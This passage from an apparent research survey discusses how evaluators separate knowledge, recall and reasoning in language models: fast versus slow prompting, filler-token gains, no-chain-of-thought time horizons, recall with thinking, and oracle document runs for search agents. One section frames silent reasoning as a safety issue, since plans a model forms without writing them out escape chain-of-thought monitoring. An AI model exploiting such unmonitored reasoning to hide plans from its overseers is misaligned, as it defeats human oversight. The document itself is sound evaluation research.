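Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, turn the comparison into an explicit method for separating the two abilities. They borrow from a psychological theory that distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. In their account, a model first retrieves an answer from memory and then, if it can write out its reasoning, adjusts that answer. This gives two definitions:

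- knowledge = accuracy with fast thinking
- reasoning = accuracy with slow thinking − accuracy with fast thinking

The fast prompt requires a one-letter reply with no explanation. The slow prompt asks for a long section of thought followed by a solution. For reasoning models, the slow prompt is the question alone.

The method also divides the reasoning score into gains and losses, like the counts in the previous section. *Correction* is the share of questions that change from wrong to right, and *overthinking* is the share that change from right to wrong. On MMLU, the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights was right on 67.8% of questions and wrong on 32.2% in the fast run. Slow thinking corrected 36.5% of the wrong answers, which added 11.8 points, and made 11.4% of the right answers wrong, which subtracted 7.7 points, for a net gain of about 4 points.

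Yang and colleagues tested 15 models. The table gives six of their MMLU results, in percent. The number after each name is the model's size in billions of weights.

| Model | Fast | Slow | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 53.9 | 50.0 | 29.9 | 32.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 67.8 | 71.8 | 36.5 | 11.4 |
| Qwen 32B | 79.5 | 81.1 | 33.9 | 6.8 |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning model) | 77.7 | 85.6 | 54.6 | 5.5 |
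| Llama 1B | 35.1 | 35.1 | 29.4 | 52.6 |
| Llama 70B | 81.1 | 82.4 | 38.1 | 7.2 |

The results by subject agree with those of Sprague and colleagues. Averaged over the 15 models, slow thinking added 19.0 points in mathematics, 11.5 in physics and 8.6 in chemistry. It added nothing in psychology and sociology, and it lowered scores by 3.0 points in political science, where 10 of the 15 models did worse. Yang and colleagues explain that mistakes in such subjects come from missing facts, so reasoning can correct few of them but can still lead the model to abandon a right answer.

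Larger models improved mostly in their fast scores. From the smallest to the largest ordinary Qwen model, the fast score rose by 25.6 points, while the gain from slow thinking rose by 5.4. Yang and colleagues conclude that size improves knowledge more than reasoning, and that it affects reasoning mainly by making models more "prudent", meaning less likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one. From Llama 1B to Llama 70B, the share of right answers lost fell from 52.6% to 7.2%, while the share of wrong answers corrected rose only from 29.4% to 38.1%.

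Guessing probably explains part of this. A model that picked one of four options at random in both runs would "lose" 75% of its right answers and "correct" 25% of its wrong ones. Llama 1B scored 35.1%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Many of the answers it lost were probably lucky guesses that it did not repeat in the second run, which has little to do with prudence.

### The assumption behind the method

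The two definitions work only if a fast answer comes from retrieval alone, and one of the paper's examples makes this doubtful. The question is how many ways a department can assign 20 courses to 10 professors if each professor teaches two. The fast answer is the correct option, 20!/2¹⁰. The model may have guessed or seen the problem before, but it may also have worked out the answer without writing out the steps.

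Another test by Yang and colleagues also exposes a problem with their definition. They added a sentence to the mathematics questions suggesting that a particular wrong option seemed correct. The fast score of a model with 1.5 billion weights dropped from 39% to 8%, while its slow score dropped from 62% to 40%. The researchers take this as evidence that reasoning protects against misleading suggestions, which is plausible. But by their definition, the model also lost 31 points of knowledge, although its weights had not changed. The fast score therefore measures how a model reacts to a prompt as well as what it has stored.

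The definition of reasoning also has problems. In the formula for slow thinking, the model revises its fast answer, but in the experiment, the slow prompt contains only instructions and the question. The model therefore has no earlier answer to revise, and a "correction" is a difference between two separate attempts. Some of the gain from slow thinking may also come from better recall of facts, which the method would count as reasoning.

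Yang and colleagues also examined activity inside two of the models, which process text in a series of layers. Activity in the early layers, near the input, was similar in both modes, while activity in the later layers differed. They infer that knowledge retrieval happens in the early layers and reasoning in the later ones. But the pattern may have a simpler explanation, because both prompts contain the same question, which the early layers have to process either way. The later layers then have to prepare different outputs, either a single letter or the start of an essay.

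Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is simplified and may not capture what happens in a model. It is still a useful way to count gains and losses, but the data do not support the labels "knowledge" and "reasoning".

### How a model can reason without writing

A direct prompt limits how many steps a model can chain together, but it does not prevent reasoning. A model runs through all its layers, often dozens, before it produces a token, and each layer can build on the results of the one before. The model can therefore work through a short chain of steps without writing any of them down. Writing a step down lets the chain continue, because the result then goes through all the layers again.

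Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested how well models answer without written steps, using 907 fairly easy competition maths problems. One problem is to find the area of an isosceles trapezoid with legs of 30 cm, diagonals of 40 cm and a longer base of 50 cm. A person might notice that a leg, a diagonal and the longer base form a right-angled triangle, then work out a height of 24 cm, a shorter base of 14 cm and an area of 768 cm². Claude Opus 4.5 gave the right answer without written steps, given a prompt that repeated the problem five times.

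On the whole set, with each problem stated once, Opus 4.5 scored 45.2% when it had to answer immediately and 90.6% when it could reason at length. Under Yang and colleagues' definitions, about 45 points would be knowledge and 45 would be reasoning. But the immediate score rose to 51.2% when the prompt stated each problem five times. Putting the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem had almost the same effect (51.0%), and so did 300 words of dummy Latin. None of these changes adds any mathematical information, so the 6 extra points can hardly be knowledge.

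The likely explanation is that the model also computes internal values at each extra token and can use them when it produces the answer. The extra tokens let the model do more work in parallel, although they do not make the chain of layers longer. Greenblatt notes that the benefit may be limited to arithmetic, and the problems contain a lot of it. In a second test, models evaluated expressions with five to seven operations on whole numbers between −99 and 99. The table shows the percentage of immediate answers that were correct.

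| Model | Problem stated once | Stated ten times | Followed by counting to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 59.8 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 68.3 | 31.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4o | 15.0 | 14.3 | 14.2 |

The ability to benefit from filler in the prompt is fairly new. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) found that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on common question-answering and mathematics tests when the prompt included meaningless filler. In Greenblatt's tests, Claude 3 Opus was the first model to benefit measurably. Assuming that a direct run involves little reasoning was a better approximation for the older models than it is for current ones.

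A high direct score can come from memorised answers as well as from knowledge of the subject or silent calculation. Greenblatt avoided several well-known competition sets because Opus 4.5 answered 80 to 90% of their problems immediately, and did about as well on the hard ones as on the easy ones. One would expect this if the model had memorised the answers.

### Measuring silent reasoning in minutes

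*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to 43 benchmarks and 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026). Its motivation is safety, since developers read a model's written reasoning to catch dangerous plans and cannot catch plans this way if the model makes them without writing.

The benchmarks cover mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, tool use and other tasks. To put them on one scale, the researchers estimated how long each question takes a person with a calculator, pencil and paper. They used measured times for some benchmarks, small trials for others, and estimates from Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest. For each model, they fitted a curve relating the chance of a correct immediate answer to the logarithm of the human time. The model's *time horizon* is the human time at which the curve crosses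 50%.

GPT-5.5's time horizon without written reasoning is about three minutes. Across the models, this horizon has doubled roughly every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 167 to 691 days. As a check, Ward and colleagues also measured difficulty by the smallest number of reasoning tokens that o3-mini needed for a correct answer in eight attempts. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 reaches 50% accuracy on questions that take o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, or a page or two of reasoning. The doubling time on this measure is 437 days.

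Horizons with written reasoning have grown faster. Kwa and colleagues had earlier found that they doubled every 182 days on software tasks with reasoning allowed. The two trends separated after GPT-4, which Ward and colleagues attribute to developers getting most of their later gains from written reasoning. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that the difference between direct and step-by-step runs has widened even though direct runs have improved.

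Ward and colleagues point out that some of their questions test factual recall, so the horizon does not measure reasoning alone. A person may need minutes to work out something that a model has memorized, and such a question would lengthen the horizon without any silent reasoning. They included many questions that depend heavily on reasoning, and think the result reflects reasoning well but imperfectly.

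In November 2026, an OpenAI study by Wang, Low and colleagues, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reported that reasoning without written steps improves as a base model's *perplexity* falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a base model has completed only the first stage of training, text prediction. Some changes to the model's architecture also help. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (Draganover, 2026) gives further evidence of the link with perplexity and mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a *looped transformer*, a model that sends its computation through the same layers more than once. This allows a longer chain of steps before each token.

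Lower perplexity is a basic aim of training, so silent reasoning will probably keep improving without anyone trying to improve it. An evaluator comparing an old and a new model's direct scores therefore can't assume that the difference comes from additional knowledge.

### Getting a usable direct run

A direct run should exclude written reasoning, even if it cannot exclude all reasoning. Instructing the model to answer directly may not be enough, since Ward and colleagues note that some models write out their reasoning even when it is unnecessary. This is hard to prevent when the task needs a long answer. For example, a model that writes a program can reason in the comments. If written reasoning gets into the direct run, the direct score is too high and the gain from step-by-step reasoning looks too small.

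Researchers have several ways to prevent this. Yang and colleagues allowed only one letter, and Ward and colleagues used software to constrain the output's format. Greenblatt showed the models ten worked examples of immediate answers and, where the system allowed it, started the model's reply with "Answer:" so that it had to give the answer next. Sprague and colleagues recorded where the answer appeared in each response to confirm that it came early. This check takes little work and can be run on responses an evaluator has already collected.

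Stricter control can cause the opposite error, making the direct score too low and the gain from reasoning look too large. Developers train reasoning models largely on responses that give the answer after long reasoning. Answering at once is therefore rare in training, and a model forced to do it may perform worse than its knowledge and silent reasoning would allow. Ward and colleagues give this as one reason to treat their horizons as lower bounds.

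In Yang and colleagues' fast run, the reasoning model QwQ 32B scored 77.7%, while the ordinary Qwen model of the same size scored 79.5%. This could mean that the reasoning model knows less, but it seems at least as likely that it was worse at answering with a single letter. The form of a direct prompt can also matter a lot in arithmetic. Stating the problem ten times raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 15 points, while adding a count to 100 lowered it by 21.

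On Greenblatt's competition problems, Opus 4.5 scored 45.4 points higher with reasoning than with a direct prompt that stated each problem once, but 39.1 points higher than with one that stated it ten times. An evaluator should therefore try several prompts for both the direct and step-by-step runs and report the best of each, preferably using separate questions to choose them.

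## Step-by-step answers as a way of remembering

Written reasoning helps with mathematics because the model has steps to carry out. It also helps with questions that have no steps, such as who wrote a certain book, where it seems to help the model recall a stored fact. The fast-and-slow method of Yang, Gao and Wu counts this gain as reasoning.

### Profiling 2,150 facts

The most detailed measurements come from Calderon and colleagues, who built a benchmark called WikiProfile from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia, with ten questions for each fact. One fact concerns Love and Money, a Scottish band that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of the band Friends Again.

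| Task | Number | What the model gets |
|---|---|---|
| Priming | 2 | The Wikipedia passage up to the words "along with bassist", either to continue or with a question at the end |
| Direct question | 2 phrasings | Who was the bassist that formed Love and Money with the three others? |
| Reverse question | 2 phrasings | Which band did Bobby Paterson form with three members of Friends Again? |
| Multiple choice | 4 | The direct and reverse questions, each with four options |

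The researchers tested 13 models with thinking on and off and collected eight responses per question, about 4.5 million in total. GPT-4.1 and the Gemma3 models have no built-in thinking mode, so they received a chain-of-thought prompt instead.

Another model graded the responses. If c responses to question q are correct and i are incorrect, the question's grade is:

g(q) = c / (c + i)

The formula excludes responses that are only partly right or do not attempt an answer, so three correct responses, one incorrect response and four excluded responses give a grade of 3/4. A model passes a question if its grade is above 0.5. It *encodes* a fact if it passes either priming task with thinking off, and *knows* the fact if it passes all four direct and reverse questions. The researchers check knowledge both with and without thinking.

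Together, these results place each fact in one of five profiles. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for four of the models.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma3-27B | Gemma3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
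| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

For fewer than 0.5% of facts, a model answered correctly without thinking but failed both priming tasks. The researchers treat these cases as noise.

GPT-5 and the Gemini-3 models encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall roughly 25 to 33% of all facts. Small models mostly lacked the facts. As the Gemma3 models grew from 1 billion to 27 billion weights, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23%, and recall failures made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

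In models with a built-in thinking mode, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, compared with only 5 to 20% of the facts that were not encoded. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps models retrieve what they have stored, since one would expect a smaller difference if it worked mainly by deducing answers from other facts.

For the best models, the lower rate is based on few facts. Gemini-3-Pro failed to encode only about 40. GPT-5-mini is a better test because it failed to encode about 360, and thinking recovered 19% of them. The researchers acknowledge that a model that hasn't stored a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to deduce it. But they argue that questions about a single fact don't need complex deduction, so retrieval is the simpler explanation.

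### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall was weakest for rare facts. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones without thinking. Thinking added 11.3 percentage points for popular facts and 20.1 for rare ones.

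Reverse questions were also harder. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. Thinking reduced this gap from about 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice form, however, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and nine of the 13 models did better on them. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have stored the link in both directions but struggle to produce the answer in reverse.

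The multiple-choice evidence may be weaker than it appears, because a reverse question can rule out some of its own options. For example, the question about Bobby Paterson mentions Friends Again, which is also one of its four options. Another concern is that the priming tasks have the same answer as the direct questions, so looking only at encoded facts might favour the direct questions. The researchers repeated the analysis on all facts and within each type of answer, such as people or places, and the pattern remained.

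### Are the definitions fair?

The priming passage is side information with a median length of 100 words, so a model might work out the missing name from it without having stored the fact. Turning thinking off limits such inference, and Calderon and colleagues also used a model to remove passages with easily guessed answers. They instructed this model to reject a passage about the Strait of Hormuz that gives its Persian name just before the missing word "Iran", but to accept one about a stadium in Athens that hosted the opening ceremony of the "first modern Olympics", although the location is a strong hint.

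Gemma3-1B encoded only 14% of the facts, so most passages do not reveal the answer to a weak model. A stronger model could infer more from the same clues, and it can still reason silently with thinking turned off. An evaluator could measure this effect with passages about events after the model's training ended.

The other problem is that encoding requires one success out of two tasks, while knowledge requires four out of four. Suppose a model had an independent 80% chance of passing each question, with or without the passage. It would encode 1 − 0.2² = 96% of the facts but know only 0.8⁴ = 41% of them. The 55-point gap would come entirely from the scoring rule. In practice, a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the others, so the true effect is smaller.

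Calderon and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that one successful reproduction is enough to show storage, whereas knowledge should not depend on how someone asks. They also tried other pass marks, up to 0.99. Frontier models still encoded nearly all the facts, and more than 10% of facts were known only with thinking. But raising the pass mark does not remove the difference between "any" and "all".

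Without thinking, GPT-5 failed to recall about 35% of its encoded facts under the full definition. It would fail on 17% if it only had to pass the two direct questions, so roughly half of the apparent recall problem comes from also requiring the reverse questions. The remaining 17% is still substantial, but "recall failure" often means that the model can produce the fact in one direction but not the other.

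Other choices seem to matter less. A grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the original one on 98.2% of a sample of responses. Rephrasing the questions had no significant effect in any of 104 comparisons.

### Answers that repeated sampling does not reach

Thinking could improve recall by making a model more reliable at giving answers it already gives occasionally, or by bringing out answers it would almost never give otherwise. To find out which, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, sampled up to 100 answers per question from Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, with thinking on and off. They used the 1,000 difficult factual questions in SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 simple template questions from EntityQuestions, such as "Who is the author of [X]?"

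Their measure, *pass@k*, is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If c of n sampled answers are correct, the usual estimate is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a question with 2 correct answers out of 100, pass@1 is 2% and pass@10 is about 19%.

Thinking gave higher pass@k scores for every model on both tests, and the gap often widened as k grew to 100 attempts. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, thinking nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k. If thinking only made occasional correct answers more reliable, the curves with and without thinking should meet as k grows, because enough attempts without thinking would reach the same answers. They did not meet within 100 attempts.

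The gains do not seem to come from breaking complex questions into parts. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions involve a single fact, and the researchers found no evidence that thinking helped more with the rest, though these were too few for a precise comparison.

Pass@k can overstate what a model remembers, because a model that guesses more widely will also hit more right answers. This matters most when there are few possible answers, as with years. Gekhman and colleagues chose EntityQuestions relations whose answers are hard to guess, which reduces the problem on that dataset.

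Calderon and colleagues tested the same alternative by measuring consistency. Wider guessing should make a model more likely to get at least one of eight responses right, but not more likely to get nearly all of them right. In the models with built-in thinking, thinking increased both likelihoods. In most of the Gemma3 models, the chain-of-thought prompt made at least one correct response more likely but consistently correct responses less likely, as wider guessing would. Step-by-step prompting and built-in thinking may therefore affect recall differently, although these models also differ in many other ways.

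### Extra computation and related facts

Part of the benefit comes from the length of the reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the thinking mode alone does not explain the gain. The model apparently used the extra tokens for computation it did not write out, as in Greenblatt's experiments with filler text.

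With its real reasoning, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9% on slightly smaller sets of the same questions, so the filler accounts for most of the gain on a single attempt. The content of the reasoning matters more over many attempts, where filler never matched real reasoning. On SimpleQA-Verified, adding filler improved performance up to about 2,048 tokens, after which performance declined.

To test whether the content of the reasoning mattered, Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's reasoning. They removed facts already in the question and any statement that linked either the correct answer or the model's own answer to the question. They then gave the remaining facts to the same model with thinking off. It did much better than with meaningless text of similar length, and the facts recovered most of the pass@k gain from thinking. They call this effect *factual priming*.

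One question was about the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking off, the model answered Jitari Malla, which is wrong. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. It also answered Birendra with thinking off when given that list without the tenth king. When given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

This is close to an oracle run in which the model writes its own side information, so leakage is a concern here too. The filter left in statements that mentioned the answer in some other context, but a stricter version removed every fact that mentioned it. The facts then helped less, but still considerably more than filler.

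### False facts and longer reasoning

When a model primes its answer by recalling facts, false ones can also lead it to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues checked each extracted fact with a model that could search the web. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was correct in 41.4% of cases when all the checked facts were true, and in 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

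Much of this difference could arise because hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared responses to the same question, plotting the success rate with false facts against the success rate without them. A line through the origin with a slope of 1 would mean no difference, and the fitted slopes were 0.84 and 0.86. These slopes still suggest that false facts do harm, but less than the overall percentages suggest. The correlation may also not be causal, since a reasoning attempt that starts badly may produce both a false fact and a wrong answer.

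Choosing only responses whose facts were all true would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. This selection requires checking the facts against the web, so the higher scores don't measure what the model can do alone.

Longer thinking does not reliably help a model recall more. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* compares different amounts of thinking in 14 models. When o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens, its accuracy hardly changed. The share of SimpleQA questions that gpt-oss-20b answered wrongly was about 25 percentage points higher at high effort than at low effort, and 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had declined to answer at low effort. In one case, it first suggested that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005",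 then invented supporting details and ended up fairly sure of the wrong year.

These results are compatible with the gains from thinking, because turning thinking on can help even if extending it does not. But they show that evaluators should report wrong answers and refusals separately. Otherwise, a model that only guesses more often can seem to have remembered more.

### Prompts that improve recall

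Even models with a thinking mode do not always use it well for recall. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) added "think step-by-step" to prompts for four reasoning models. This raised scores by an average of 0.8 points across TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Forcing the thinking section to be empty lowered scores by an average of 6.9 points in the three models tested this way. On TriviaQA, GPT-OSS-20B scored 45.2% with no thinking, 60.1% with ordinary thinking and 61.2% with the added words.

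Ma and Hewitt argue that the models had already learned to reason well about mathematics but not about their own knowledge, since the added words did not help on a mathematics test. Three models did not improve on that test, but GPT-5.2 gained 1.2 points, about as much as it gained on the factual questions.

More specific instructions can have a much larger effect. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same families. One task was to identify medical codes, such as 57.95 for replacing a urinary catheter. A *structured* prompt told the model to recall the levels of the classification one by one before answering. For PopQA, a set of questions often about obscure people and things, it told the model to go through related facts. The table shows the percentage of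 questions that two DeepSeek models answered correctly, by majority vote over three attempts.

| Test | Model | Direct prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical codes | V3 (ordinary) | 54.1 | 63.2 | 71.7 |
| Medical codes | R1 (reasoning) | 77.8 | 79.0 | 79.2 |
| PopQA | V3 (ordinary) | 43.0 | 50.5 | 56.9 |
| PopQA | R1 (reasoning) | 51.3 | 55.7 | 56.9 |

The structured prompt reduced the gap between the models from 23.7 to 7.5 points on medical codes and closed it on PopQA. It supplied a method but no facts, so V3 must already have had much of the information that seemed to be missing. But the medical questions are multiple-choice, so a model that knows only that codes starting with 57 concern the bladder can rule out some options. PopQA is better evidence of recall because the model has to produce the answer itself.

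Sprague and colleagues may have found so little benefit from written reasoning outside mathematics partly because many of their knowledge questions were multiple choice. Reasoning helps less when a model has to recognise an answer on a list than when it has to recall a name.

### Training a model to recall

Reinforcement learning can improve recall further. The model attempts questions, its answers are scored automatically, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to correct answers. Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B this way on TriviaQA, letting it reason first but scoring only its final answer and format. On new TriviaQA questions, its score rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. Its score for exact wording rose much more, from 36.5% to 63.6%, partly because the model learned to give answers in the expected form.

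Among tests not used in training, the score on Natural Questions also rose, from 30.7% to 34.9%, but the gain on SimpleQA was too small to distinguish from chance. The model's reasoning became slightly longer but not visibly better, and often the model just named the correct answer sooner. Ma and Hewitt suggest that the best reasoning for recall may be whatever helps the model retrieve the fact, whether or not it makes sense to a reader.

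Zhang and colleagues tried to separate better recall from the learning of new facts. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on obscure facts, then tested it on common facts that it had failed to give in three attempts before training. The common facts involved different kinds of relation from the obscure ones. The model answered 10.1% of them correctly, compared with 0.96% after ordinary training on the same questions and answers. The common facts appeared often in large text collections, but the researchers could not check whether they were in Qwen's own training data. KRUX's experiments with science questions also suggest that reasoning training helps models recall facts they already have.

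Models can improve in this way without writing out their reasoning. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on models that had to answer at once. They removed test questions about any fact in the training set. On Natural Questions, the score of a Llama model with 8 billion weights rose from 30.2% to 46.4%, and that of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights rose from 21.4% to 34.1%. Across three models and three tests, the average relative gain was about 27%. Step-by-step prompts without the training produced smaller and less consistent gains. On SimpleQA, where the models rarely produced a correct answer to reward, training made no meaningful difference.

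The researchers had also sampled 128 answers per question before training. Among questions the model originally got wrong, training fixed about 52% of those with 9 to 16 correct samples and 6 to 13% of those with none. Some fixes to questions with no correct samples may be better guesses. But 128 failures are also consistent with a success rate of up to about 2%, so they don't show that the model lacks the fact.

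With up to 256 attempts per question, the untrained models nearly caught up with the trained ones, so training had mostly made the models more reliable at giving answers they could already reach. In Gekhman and colleagues' tests, however, thinking kept its advantage across 100 attempts. In both cases, the model's score on factual questions rose without anyone supplying the missing facts. Two models could have the same facts in their weights and still differ by more than ten points in a direct run because one has had more practice at recalling them.

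## Supplying the right documents: question answering and search

Better prompts and training help a model recall facts it has stored, but a prompt that adds no information cannot supply facts the model lacks. A search system can supply them by adding documents to the prompt. In an oracle run, the evaluator skips the search and adds documents already known to be the right ones. Subtracting the score with real search from the oracle score gives an estimate of how much search errors reduce accuracy.

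### Filling in a blank

Petroni and colleagues ran their oracle test on BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words instead of writing replies. Each of the nearly 40,000 questions was a factual statement with one word removed, such as the last word of "X was born in Y". An answer counted as correct if BERT's most probable word was the one removed. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers with no passage and with four kinds of passage.

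| Passage supplied | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5 |
| Misleading: a passage about another subject, with a different answer | 30.0 |
| Text written by another language model | 29.0 |
| First paragraph from a search system | 42.8 |
| Oracle: up to five sentences from Wikipedia matched to the fact | 63.6 |

The stated aim of the oracle passages was to test whether BERT could use text known to be relevant, and it clearly could. The oracle score also suggests how much a better search system could help. The search system used raised the average by 12.3 points, a little over a third of the 33.1 points gained with oracle passages.

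Every oracle passage contained true information about the subject, but some did not contain the answer, so not all of the remaining errors were reading failures. Accuracy rose from 1.4% to 98.1% on birth dates, but it reached only 52.4% on relations where one subject can have several objects, perhaps partly because some blanks had more than one reasonable answer.

The layout of the prompt also mattered. The scores above come from prompts that separated the passage from the question with BERT's special marker for dividing two pieces of text. Without the marker, misleading passages lowered the score by 12.4 points instead of 0.5. A low score with documents can therefore result from how the evaluator presents them.

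### Questions that need several articles

A model can fill in a blank about a birthplace from one sentence, but some questions require several documents. *Fact, Fetch, and Reason* (Krishna, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) introduced FRAMES, a set of 824 questions that each require between 2 and 15 Wikipedia articles. For one question, the model must give, in Roman numerals, the year five years after the founding of the largest country in North America. It has to identify Canada, find the year 1867, add five and convert the result to MDCCCLXXII.

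Gemini 1.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, answered 40.8% of the questions with no articles and 47.4% with four articles from a keyword search. When it wrote its own search queries over five rounds, it reached 66%. With all the articles the question writers had used, it scored 72.9%. Krishna and colleagues call the score with no articles a lower bound and the score with all of them an upper bound. The five rounds of search achieved almost 80% of the possible gain between those bounds.

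The comparison is not quite even, because the search prompts included examples of good queries and an instruction to think step by step, while the oracle prompt contained only the question and the articles. The model did better on numerical questions with search than in the oracle run, so 72.9% is not a firm upper limit.

About 80% of the errors in the oracle run were on questions that involved numbers, tables or a final conversion, such as the one to Roman numerals. Krishna and colleagues conclude that the model had all the relevant facts and failed to reason from them. That is probably true in many cases, but sorting errors by question type doesn't identify the mistake the model made. For example, a model that copies a figure from the wrong row of a table has misread the article, even if its reasoning is sound.

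### Searching a fixed collection

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. When a search agent (a model that can search repeatedly before answering) fails one of them on the live web, an evaluator cannot easily tell whether it missed the right page or misread it. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) solved this problem by building a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and asked it to find web pages supporting every clue. Student annotators spent more than 400 hours checking these pages and looking for missing ones. The final set has 830 questions, with an average of 6.1 evidence documents each. The rest of the collection consists of similar-looking distractors.

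The researchers tested models with a basic keyword search, with a stronger search that compares texts by meaning, and with all the evidence documents in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of them.

| Documents | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 14.58 | 3.49 | 11.09 |
| Stronger search | 35.42 | 10.36 | 25.06 |
| All evidence | 93.49 | 83.25 | 10.24 |

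Chen and colleagues conclude that open models such as Qwen3-32B are nearly as good as proprietary ones at answering from documents and fall behind mainly in using search. The difference between the two models shrinks from 25 to 10 points when they are given the evidence instead of using the stronger search. But with keyword search it was only 11 points, because both models did so badly.

Other results support their conclusion better. For 50 of the questions Qwen missed in the oracle run, the evidence was too long to fit in its prompt. If it had answered all 50 correctly, it would have been only about 4 points behind. With search, Qwen averaged fewer than one query per question, while GPT-4.1 averaged about nine and GPT-5 more than 20. GPT-5 scored 70.12% with the stronger search.

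### Reading the two scores together

GPT-4.1 scored 58 points higher with the evidence than with the stronger search. This gap doesn't measure the search system alone, because the oracle run also removes the agent's need to choose queries, decide when to stop and ignore distractors. The oracle run also changed how much the model could read, since the search tool displayed only the first 512 tokens of each document. When the researchers let GPT-4.1 open whole documents, its score with search rose from 35.42% to 43.61%.

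Replacing one component at a time helps separate the quality of the search from the agent's skill in using it, which two scores alone would not do. With GPT-4.1 unchanged, the stronger search system added 21 points, a fair measure of what the search system contributes for that model.

GPT-4.1 missed 6.5% of the questions in the oracle run. Annotators reviewed each missed question and confirmed that the documents were sufficient, so Chen and colleagues attribute these errors to reasoning. The model could also have misread the documents, and only its written work could show which happened. The error rate is low partly because the researchers discarded questions for which they could not assemble enough evidence, and some of these were probably among the hardest.

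Search agents have since improved a great deal. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, November 2026) reported that GPT-5.4 answered 94.94% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions by searching the collection. This is higher than GPT-4.1's score with all the evidence supplied, so one model's oracle score is not an upper limit for other models. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model smaller than Qwen3-32B, reached 87.11%. GPT-5.4's score ranged from 84.70% to 94.94% depending on which of three sets of search tools it used, and the best set returned short extracts from long passages.

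Finding documents is still hard in larger collections. With the same tools, GPT-5.4 scored 51.29% on 232 questions about 6 million Wikipedia articles and 68.42% on 57 questions about 553 million web documents. The questions differ, so collection size may not explain the whole difference in scores.

A high search score can also include questions the model could have answered without searching. Vuong and colleagues checked this for Tongyi-DeepResearch, a smaller model trained for search, which scored 4.58% without tools and 80.12% with them. They did not check GPT-5.4, which may be able to answer more of the questions without tools.

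### From the right document to the right page

An evaluator can locate a problem more precisely by supplying increasingly specific information and seeing where the score rises. *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering* (Kobeissi and Langlais, 2026) did this with 150 questions about company filings. One question was what net amount customers owed the packaging company Amcor at the end of its 2020 financial year. The answer, $1,616 million, is on the balance sheet, but the filing is long and other years' filings contain nearly identical tables.

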